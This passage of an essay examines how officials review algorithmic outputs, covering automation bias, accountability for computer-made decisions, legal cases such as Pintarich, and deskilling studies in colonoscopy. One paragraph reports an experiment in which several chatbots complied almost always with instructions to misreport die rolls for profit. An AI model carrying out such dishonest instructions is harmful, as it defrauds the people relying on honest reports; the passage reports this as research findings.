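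A follow-up with 904 people also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, which means following output when it agrees with what one already believes and ignoring it otherwise. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

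When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suggested that the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, then very recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, though alert officials might also have guessed what the experiment was about and behaved better than they do at work. People often cite this research as evidence that officials use algorithms selectively, but the experiment with civil servants did not find that they do.

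Better evidence comes from a study of Dutch police officers. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 officers short descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted how the offenders would flee, and the officers chose which of two places to block. The researchers had already interviewed police officers to find out which place officers would think was right. Cash machine robbers, for example, nearly always escape by motorway in fast cars, so advice to wait near the motorway would agree with an officer's own judgement.

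Officers trusted the advice less when it conflicted with their judgement, by a little under 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. A short explanation of the advice made no significant difference to their trust. Neither place was known to be correct, so the experiment can't show how often officers would accept a mistake. But it suggests that they would notice a wrong output that contradicts their experience but miss one that matches their prejudices. They would also tend to reject a correct output that surprises them, even though the most useful outputs are those that correct a false belief.

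Discrimination is even harder to catch. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested professionals who oversaw AI recommendations. According to the Commission, the 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy or Germany. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair.

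A reviewer whose rejections are unrelated to whether the output is right will nearly always raise the error rate. Suppose the program errs 10 per cent of the time and she rejects one recommendation in ten at random. Since most recommendations are right, most of her rejections are mistakes, and the error rate rises from 10 to 18 per cent. The professionals in the experiment may not have been careless, though. Someone can read a single loan application thoroughly and see no sign of discrimination, because it usually shows only across many applications.

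### Cadets, pathologists and changes of mind

Aircraft identification is useful to study because the experimenter knows the right answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 volunteers from West Point, the United States Army's academy for future officers. The cadets looked at a picture of an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

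The study compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022, as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). When the AI was wrong in one of the easier rounds, members of the public switched to its answer an estimated 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and scores in practice rounds. They are much lower than the cockpit figures, but they count only people who changed their minds. Someone who had already chosen the AI's wrong answer would have kept it, so the value of *a* in the review formula would be higher than these estimates.

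The public also had more reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they identified 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets. Guessing would have got 50 per cent right, and a person who is guessing loses very little by following an adviser who might know more. The gap between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality, and the cadets took the test three years later than the public. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training explains the gap, but say they cannot prove it.

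One result does suggest that the cadets used advice more intelligently than the matched members of the public. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing. The public did not distinguish between the two levels of testing. For the cadets, it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

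The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. This comparison isn't valid. For the cadets, the percentage is based on 516 trials, which is about the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice. Those trials must include many in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the correct advice and there was nothing to change, so the percentage can't be used as an estimate of r.

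Specialists also sometimes give up a correct judgement when a computer contradicts it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI support, judging whether a measured percentage was above or below 25. In 67 of those assessments, an expert changed a first judgement because the AI contradicted it. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. The experts would have been right nine more times if they had kept their first judgement whenever the AI contradicted it, although a difference this small could easily be chance.

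The researchers divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. This rate is not comparable with the cadets' 8.3 per cent, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, whereas the cadets' figure covers only rounds with wrong advice. Published rates of automation bias often differ in this way, so a reader has to find out what each one is a percentage of.

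### Faulty scores at a child welfare hotline

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know which outputs were wrong, but a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave them a chance to find out. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from public records about the family. The screen labels investigation "mandatory" for the highest-risk calls, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close one.

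For some time after the launch, the system wrongly read certain records as zero, so some of the scores it showed were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores with the right data and compared them with what the workers had done up to December 2017.

The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it arrived, but chose different ones. Among calls whose recalculated score warranted the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. But they did not follow the label blindly, since they investigated 66 per cent of all calls that carried it and 57 per cent of those that carried it only because of the fault.

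Hotline workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with an understated score, against 15 per cent of the other investigated cases in that range, so the hotline workers had evidently recognised a real difference between the cases.

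De-Arteaga and colleagues think this was possible because the workers could still hear the call and look up the correct data in the county's records. The workers had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, so the study doesn't show whether people who start with the tool would become as good at spotting its mistakes.

The study shows that officials can catch errors in real cases with a great deal at stake, but it is less clear whether their review reduced errors overall. The workers closed 34 of every 100 calls with the mandatory label, and 43 of every 100 calls given that label by mistake. If fewer than about 40 per cent of the labels were mistaken, most of the labels they overruled were correct. This is quite possible, because most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. In that case, the county would have made fewer errors, as measured by the formula, if it had investigated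 every labelled call.

But this calculation treats the model's corrected score as the right answer, which hotline workers were not supposed to do. The score estimates certain risks from past records. Workers also have to consider what the caller said and whether someone visited the family last month, so they may have good reason to close a call with a correct score of 19. "Wrong" in this study means that the computer miscalculated the score, not that the child was safe. The researchers also couldn't know how many of the mistakenly labelled calls workers would have investigated without a label, so the 57 per cent can't be treated as a rate of automation bias.

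### When officials ignore the computer

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject computer output that is better than their own judgement. In the best-known experiments, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, using data from the students' applications. Participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than a person. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a model's. The same researchers later found that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts.

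How often officials accept wrong outputs varies widely. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of the research, the policy scholar Ben Green wrote that police have followed incorrect advice from algorithms even when they were supposed to be overseeing them and were free to disagree. American judges, by contrast, regularly depart from algorithmic advice, typically for the worse. Whether these departures make decisions worse depends on how accurate judges are compared with the models, which is a separate question.

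The judges' departures from the scores clearly weakened the policy. Supporters of risk scores for defendants awaiting trial expected them to sharply reduce the number of people in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise later research that found either no effect or a much smaller one, largely because judges differed so much in how closely they followed the scores. Alex Albright's (2019) study of bail decisions in Kentucky found two patterns that widened the racial gap. Judges overruled low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely.

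Selective adherence also occurs without computers. In Maryland, people made arithmetical mistakes when calculating the sentences recommended by the state's guidelines. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly too harsh. Whether the average judge in that study looks credulous or sceptical therefore depends on which mistakes one counts.

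The kind of task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where there is a right answer that a person could in principle find. Researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even the best model is often wrong. If that pattern holds in government, officials will tend to accept miscalculated housing benefits and dismiss sound risk scores. A general warning to staff to be more sceptical of computers might then reduce the first error but make the second more common.

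### What makes acceptance more or less likely

Workload is the most obvious influence. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they have less to keep in mind, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks led people to rely more on the computer. In the pathology experiment, however, experts gave up a right answer for a wrong one about as often under time pressure as without it, roughly 7 per cent of the time. Their answers in those cases were further from the truth when they had less time, which a count of errors alone would not show.

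People who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more of the available information, which reduces automation bias. But if an office questions its staff only when they disagree with the computer, they will learn to agree with it. In Allegheny County, a worker needed approval to reject the mandatory label but not to follow it. A rule like that prevents some careless rejections, and so lowers r, but it also makes wrong labels harder to reject.

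People who repeatedly see a program make the same mistake early on can come to rely on it less, while a long run of correct answers can make them careless. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate program can still result in fewer wrong decisions, even if people miss a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose an officer accepts 40 per cent of the wrong decisions from a program that errs in 100 cases out of 1,000, and 90 per cent from one that errs in 20. She lets through 40 wrong decisions with the first program and 18 with the second.

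Knowing a little about AI may be riskier than knowing nothing. In their survey of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias was most common among people who knew somewhat more, and levelled off among those who knew most. But only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so it provides little evidence about real experts.

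The time and effort of checking probably explain much of what looks like misplaced trust. A cadet could check the AI's advice by looking at a wing, and a hotline worker could open the family's records. The benefits officer would have to find the formula and the file and redo the calculation. If that took ten minutes, her forty letters would take nearly seven hours, and she has one morning. Her value of a would be close to 100 per cent even if she had no faith in the program. Researchers who give participants plenty of time and put the contradicting evidence on the same screen are testing them under easier conditions than hers.

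*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a judge becomes more responsive to risk scores as she sees them in a larger share of her cases. If real judges behave like this, a trial that shows them scores in half their cases will underestimate how closely they would follow the scores if every case had one. The paper raises this as a possibility to allow for when planning trials, but does not present it as a measured effect.

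### Ministers and chatbots

None of these experiments tested ministers or senior advisers, and it would be difficult to design one that did. A hotline worker handles thousands of calls, so researchers can compare her decisions with what happened afterwards. A minister may see one epidemic forecast in a career, and people may still disagree ten years later about whether it was wrong. Researchers cannot calculate a or r without a set of outputs known to be right or wrong. The cadets are the participants most likely to hold high office one day, but they were about 22 and had seconds to identify an aircraft, whereas a minister may have weeks to consider a policy with colleagues who disagree.

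The experiments also used predictions, scores and short recommendations, whereas a chatbot writes whole pages. An official who reviews a generated briefing has to accept or reject every claim in it. Suppose a briefing makes 20 claims, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and she accepts 70 per cent of the wrong ones. If the mistakes are independent, she has about a 51 per cent chance of accepting at least one. She may also have caught several others and reasonably feel that she has been careful.

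Selective adherence could be a bigger problem with chatbots than with risk scores. A family's risk score does not depend on what the hotline worker hopes to see, but a chatbot may adapt its answer to the user's beliefs. If it does, and officials readily accept answers that fit their beliefs, they will be least likely to catch the errors they want to believe. Researchers could test this by giving officials chatbot briefings that contain the same planted errors. Half the briefings would answer a neutral question, and half would answer a question that reveals what the official thinks.

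## Who answers for a decision when the official only followed the output?

When nobody catches a wrong output, the person it harms will want somebody to explain the decision and correct it. Terry Winograd, who compared AI to a bureaucracy, feared that there might be nobody to ask. He was writing about expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that applied long lists of if-then rules to stored facts. Engineers got many of the rules by interviewing specialists, and called the whole collection a knowledge base.

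Winograd's *Thinking Machines: Can There Be? Are We?* (1995), first given as a talk in 1987, compares expert systems with bureaucracy as the German sociologist Max Weber described it. Weber thought bureaucracy had spread because explicit rules made officials fast and predictable, and kept their personal feelings out of official business. Winograd saw similar strengths in expert systems, and a similar rigidity when a case didn't fit the rules. He also thought that bureaucracy and expert systems both made people less committed to getting a good result. The clerk's "I just follow the rules" had become the computer user's "That's what the knowledge base says". Winograd wrote that "the result belongs to no one", because whoever writes a rule cannot be committed to what it does in situations she can't foresee, and whoever applies it cannot be committed to its wording.

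This goes too far, because voters hold a parliament to the results of its laws even though it can't foresee every case they will cover. Someone who writes a rule can promise to read the complaints and change it, even if she can't promise that it will suit a household she has never imagined. Winograd's description fits an office where nobody has made that promise. The bureaucracy that Weber described also kept files and gave each task to a particular office, which helps a complainant find out who did what. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) is more hopeful than Winograd, and suggests that AI should ideally just continue the rationalisation that earlier computers brought to public offices. Whether that would help the complainant depends on whether offices still keep files and name the officials responsible.

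Winograd meant something broader than accountability in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* likewise warns against confusing responsibility with liability, which is largely about who must pay for harm. A department can compensate a family without anyone explaining why it cut their benefit.

### Three meanings of "I merely followed the rules"

Suppose that in the household that lost £62 a month, the earner had died in January. In February his employer paid out his unused holiday, and the program wrongly counted the payment as a pay rise. His widow had already sent in the death certificate, which was in the file, but the officer signed the letter without opening the file. When the widow complained, the officer replied that she had only followed the rules.

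When the official says she followed the output, she may mean that the reduction was right because the rules count the wages that employers report and she applied them as she would to anyone else. This justification fails because the output was wrong under the rules, which count a household's income, and the widow's husband had died and was no longer earning. If the rules did count a final holiday payment as income, the official would have a good answer. Another widow in the same position would have lost the same amount, and the complaint should then go to whoever wrote the rule.

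She may instead mean it as an excuse, admitting that the reduction was wrong but saying that she could not have known. The death certificate was in the file, so she could have known if she had looked, but she did not have time to open forty files that morning. Her excuse is therefore fairly good, and much of the blame moves to the manager who set the workload. The excuse gets weaker each time she uses it, because by the third complaint about holiday pay she knows that the program makes this mistake.

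The official may also be disavowing the decision, by saying that the computer made it and she didn't. Whether that is true depends on what power she had. She could have held the letter back, so she did at least decide to let it go out. If the office had taken that power away and kept her signature for show, her disavowal would be true, but the letter would have misled the widow about who had considered her case. Somebody chose to use the program and act on its figures, and a truthful disavowal should help the widow find that person. Saying "It was the computer" doesn't help her do that, which is one reason to welcome the American court's refusal to let the government blame ChatGPT for its grant decisions.

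People switch between these meanings without noticing. For example, an officer may claim that a decision was not hers and then say "I could not have known", which is an odd thing to say about a decision she did not make. The meanings also call for different remedies. The office can respond to a bad justification by correcting the rule or the program, and to a good excuse by giving staff more time or better information. If the officer really did not make the decision, the office has to say who did.

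### Eichmann and the cog

The most famous discussion of this defence concerns a crime that is not comparable to any benefits decision. In 1961 Israel tried Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. He said he had obeyed orders and the law. Hannah Arendt, whom Weizenbaum later quoted on Vietnam, reported on the trial and published *Eichmann in Jerusalem* in 1963. She described a man who talked in clichés and seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view. She considered him thoughtless rather than stupid, and called what she had seen "the banality of evil".

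Arendt thought the court was right to convict Eichmann and supported the death sentence, though readers sometimes take her account of him for a partial excuse. She argued that even if a man was a cog in a machine, a court tries him as a person and can ask why he became a cog and went on being one. In politics, she wrote, obedience and support are the same. On this view, ignorance doesn't excuse a person who never asks what his work does to others, because he is at fault for not asking.

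Many historians think Eichmann fooled Hannah Arendt. David Cesarani's biography (2004) portrayed him as a willing and inventive organiser who had come to believe in what he was doing. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) examined what he told a circle of sympathisers in Argentina in the 1950s, before he was put on trial. He boasted to them of his part in the killing and regretted that it had not gone further. The obedient clerk was largely a role he played at his trial. Arendt's defenders reply that a convinced antisemite can also be thoughtless in her sense. Even if they are right, Eichmann's case is poor evidence that following rules turns ordinary clerks into criminals, and better evidence that people who wanted a result may later claim they were only obeying.

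Scholars of public administration have applied a version of Arendt's idea to government offices. Guy Adams and Danny Balfour used the term "administrative evil" for serious harm done by people who act properly in their professional roles and do not see that they are doing wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil* (2021), Matthew Young and colleagues asked how AI would affect the risk of such harm. They treated it partly as a problem of information. A manager who buys a system may not know how good it is and may be unable to monitor it afterwards, much as an employer may misjudge an applicant and then fail to supervise him. They argued that AI could prevent needless harm as well as cause it. For instance, a program's complete log might expose a cruel practice that no clerk had written down. These are propositions for researchers to test, and "evil" is far too strong a word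 for most errors in housing benefit letters.

### Too many people to blame, or the wrong one

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that computers put in the way of accountability, including the problem of "many hands". She and three co-authors revisited the barriers for machine learning in 2022 (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues). In the widow's case, each person played a small part: a payroll clerk reported the holiday pay as wages, a programmer failed to allow for such payments, a tester missed the fault, a manager set the workload and an officer signed. Mowshowitz had worried in 1977 about responsibility spreading through an organisation in this way. But blame doesn't have to be divided among them. If the tester and the officer could each have prevented the mistake, each failed to do so, however many others also failed.

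Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. All large programs contain errors, so a developer can dismiss any particular one as bad luck, but a tester who had tried a few cases of people who died mid-year might have found this one. Machine learning makes responsibility harder to judge, because a risk score can be badly wrong about one family even when the model works as its designers intended. There is then no bug to find, but somebody still decided that the error rate was acceptable.

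Nissenbaum's remaining barriers are blaming the computer, as the officer does, and "ownership without liability". Companies that sell software keep the rights to it while denying responsibility for what it does. If a private firm wrote the housing program, its contract may leave the council to pay for every mistake, although only the firm can inspect and correct the program.

People can also be too quick to blame one person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some workers to the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. These workers protect the technology instead, because as the nearest human operators they take the blame for a system they barely control.

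Elish's first example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much water was left, and the gauge that the operators used instead misled them. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission found systemic faults, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that the focus on their mistakes drew attention away from the designers of the control room and from managers who had put off repairs.

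The benefits officer could easily be blamed in the same way, since hers is the only name the widow has. But Elish chose her cases to explain the idea, so they can't show how common such blame is, and governments do not always let it fall on junior staff. The corruption findings over Robodebt were against two senior officials, not the people who sent the letters. A fair inquiry would examine what everyone involved could see and had the power to change, starting with the officer.

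### Experiments on delegation and blame

Officials often act on an answer the computer gives them, while a minister or manager tells the computer what to do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people who instruct a machine cheat more when they can leave the details to it.

They asked 597 people to report ten die rolls for money, at one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. An honest person would earn about 35 cents on average and a complete cheat 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and about 95 per cent of them were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine:

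| How people instructed the machine | Honest, approximately |
|---|---|
| By stating which number to report for each roll | 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of examples to train it on | 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

People got the machine to lie more often the less explicitly they had to ask for it. A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did. About half delegated whichever method they were offered, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the method was vaguer.

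Some of the difference may come from the choices people had. The dial had seven settings, so if only the accuracy end counted as honest, someone who set it at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time, close to the 15 per cent in the experiment. Someone who chose at random among the three sets of examples would have been honest 33 per cent of the time. The researchers also checked their findings against the numbers actually reported, and the main results held.

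In government, an instruction to "reduce overpayments" is much more like the dial than a list of rules. A minister who gives it to a department, or a manager who builds it into a program, never has to say "charge people money they do not owe". However, the participants cheated to earn themselves a few cents, whereas an official usually gains nothing personally from a wrongful debt. She is more likely to be motivated by a target or a minister's approval, which the experiment did not test.

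Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, for a human agent and for a chatbot. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked chatbots for more of it than humans. When an instruction asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent. The human agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, although the researchers paid them to comply. Warnings reduced the chatbots' compliance, and the most effective was a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, added to the user's message. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

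A clerk who refuses an improper instruction protects the public even if she has no say over policy. If an office replaces her with a program that complies, nobody objects to the instruction, and the manager who gave it is more clearly responsible for the result.

An official might hope that the public will blame her less if she took a computer's advice. The evidence is thin and mixed. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl reported that people who delegate a task to a machine rather than a person may be punished less when it goes badly. Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy (2024) found no such protection for judges in survey experiments on representative American samples. The judge either followed or rejected an algorithm's advice, and neither choice changed the blame as critics had feared. Advice from an algorithm also made no significant difference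 compared with advice from other sources. Respondents did blame a judge more if they thought he had abdicated his responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm. They were judging strangers in a short description, so the results are weak evidence of how people would react to a decision about themselves. An official who wrongly expects the computer to protect her from blame may still be less careful.

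### When following the rules is unlawful

In English law and systems derived from it, such as Australia's, when a statute gives an official discretion, she must use it. She may not "fetter" it, that is, bind herself in advance to decide every case by a fixed policy. An official who tells a court that she only followed a policy may therefore be admitting that she acted unlawfully.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, decided by the House of Lords in 1970. The government could give firms grants towards new equipment, but had a policy of refusing them for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. It got no grant for them and lost its case. Lord Reid said that a ministry handling a great many applications will naturally develop a policy, perhaps one so precise that it could be called a rule. This is lawful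 as long as the ministry is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

An official must not hand her discretion to somebody else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a firm wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed his decision because he had in effect let the agriculture minister make it. An officer would be acting much like the housing minister if a statute let her excuse late claims for good cause and she refused every one that a program scored above 15. A court would still have to look at the particular statute and at whether she was ever willing to depart from the score.

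These rules apply only where the law gives the official a choice, and the Dutch courts ruled for years that childcare law gave the tax office none. They don't help the widow, because her complaint is that the figure was wrong, and no official has discretion to count a dead man's wages. It is also hard to prove that an official has a closed mind, because an office can invite every claimant to comment and still confirm every score.

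### The letter that nobody read

The rule against fettering assumes that somebody has made a decision. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter that looked like a decision but no official had read. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. A tax officer, Ian Celantano, spoke to both men and understood that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the request.

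Celantano then entered some details into one of hundreds of templates, and a computer produced a letter that went out from another location. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" "inclusive" of estimated interest. Celantano had not read the letter and could not explain how the sentence about interest came to be included. According to the tax office's account in Accountants Daily, the system would not have let him change the wording or the interest figure. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed money based on it and paid on time. The tax office later said it had issued the letter in error and demanded most of the remaining interest.

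All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision, despite what the letter implied. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases were unlikely to arise often.

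Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown what looked like a decision because it differed from what they had in mind. If Celantano had dictated a letter, then signed and posted a mistyped copy without checking it, Kerr would have held the tax office to that too. He wrote that the law's idea of a decision "cannot be static" now that computers make some decisions with no human thought.

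The majority's view has some merit. On its natural reading, the letter gave up about A$318,000 of public money because of a sentence that nobody had chosen for this case. The tax office had also declined to argue that it had made an invalid decision, and the judges would not let Pintarich add new arguments based on contract or estoppel, the doctrine that can hold people to what they have led others to rely on. But Pintarich had done nothing wrong and had no reason to suspect a mistake, and it is uncomfortable that not reading the letter helped the tax office avoid being bound by it. The ruling doesn't contradict the one in the American grants case, because officials there meant to end the grants and adopted ChatGPT's answers in doing so, whereas Celantano never meant to cancel the interest.

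The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. The Tax Institute (2018) published a commentary complaining that fine points about what counts as a decision are of practically no help in running a modern tax system. A senior tax officer called the refusal to cancel the interest "a bad look", which gave an academic article on the case its title, *‘It is a bad look’*. In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) asked how far the traditional doctrines still suit automated government. The majority's test could also defeat people who want to challenge a computer-generated letter. If no official thought about a refusal before the computer sent it, an agency might argue that there is no decision for a court to review.

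Parliaments can close that gap by statute. As Kerr noted, some Australian laws, including one on registering business names, already treat a computer's decision as the agency's own. A similar provision might have bound the tax office to the letter it sent Pintarich. But he would still not have known who wrote the sentence about interest or who decided to include it in the template.

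## Does relying on computer output weaken judgement over time?

Ian Celantano, the tax officer in the *Pintarich* case, could not explain how a sentence about interest got into a letter from his office. Officials who write and check fewer letters themselves might get worse at noticing such sentences. Mowshowitz thought so in 1977, comparing moral judgement to a motor skill that needs exercise. People who make this claim today often say that judgement "erodes", a word that covers at least four different things.

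Suppose the benefits officer has been signing the program's letters for ten years. She may have forgotten how to work out a household's benefit. A younger colleague who joined after the program arrived may never have learned. Or either may know how but no longer make the effort. Or the office may have let so many people go, and kept so few notes on how the program works, that even skilled staff can't check the letters.

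Deskilling usually means losing an ability through lack of use, but people also use the word for never acquiring it. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) separates the two and calls the failure to acquire a skill "upskilling inhibition".

To show that the officer's skill has faded, a researcher would have to test her before she started using the program and again years later, both times without it. The researcher would also need to compare her office with a similar one that never had the program, because benefit rules and claimants also change over ten years. To find out whether newcomers fail to learn, the researcher could randomly assign trainees to learn with or without the program, then test them all without it. If people are only making less effort, their performance should recover as soon as they have a good reason to try.

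Testing individual officers would not show what the organisation has lost. Suppose 20 officers each used to handle 40 letters a day, and the program lets the office manage with five. Those five may be as good as before, but at ten minutes a letter they can check only about 200 of the 800 letters that go out each day.

### Doctors on the days without AI

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Loss of skill is easy to study here because researchers can count how often a doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a clinic can switch the AI off.

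Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Zhou's (2025) summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

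A fall of six percentage points is large, but the study was observational, and something else may have changed between the two periods. Zhou notes that the patients differed and that it is unclear whether those examined without AI were chosen purely at random. One difference strengthens the result, because more of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the doctors should have found slightly more of them. More seriously, the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. If they were busier that winter and hurried, they would have missed more adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI.

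The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost exactly the same rate before and after. These adenomas are rare, so the study could easily have missed a real change, but there is no sign in its results that the doctors overlooked more of them.

Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years, especially as the doctors still worked without AI on some days. It seems more likely that they had got used to help and looked less carefully without it. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when an AI system was marking them. If this habit carries over to days without AI, doctors would detect less even though they could still search as well as before if they tried. Either this or a real loss of skill could explain the Polish figures.

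Budzyń and colleagues also warned that trials of AI may overstate its benefit if the doctors working without it have already lost skill through using it. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. If earlier use of AI had lowered the unaided rate by six percentage points, three quarters of the eight-point gain would only make up for that loss. Zhou points out that nobody can tell whether this happened without checking if the doctors working unaided in each trial had used AI before. A benefits office could make the same mistake if it switched its program off for a week and found that staff made more errors. It might conclude that the program was a great help, even though the same staff had made fewer errors unaided before the program was introduced.

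### A Norwegian trial that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the Polish study. Yuichi Mori worked on both. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

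| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it. Their later results differed from their starting point mostly because the three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start did few of the later examinations. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

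This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish result. The margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones that doctors miss when their attention slips. The experienced doctors found no more with AI than without it, and some doctors in the trial were disturbed by its sound signal. The experienced doctors may therefore have hardly relied on the AI, which would make them unlikely to lose skill by using it.

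Another difference is that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians were tested after it had been taken away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. That would fit a change in habits of attention better than a lost ability, though nobody has followed the same doctors through both situations. An official who uses a program every day and occasionally has to work without it is in much the same position as the Polish doctors.

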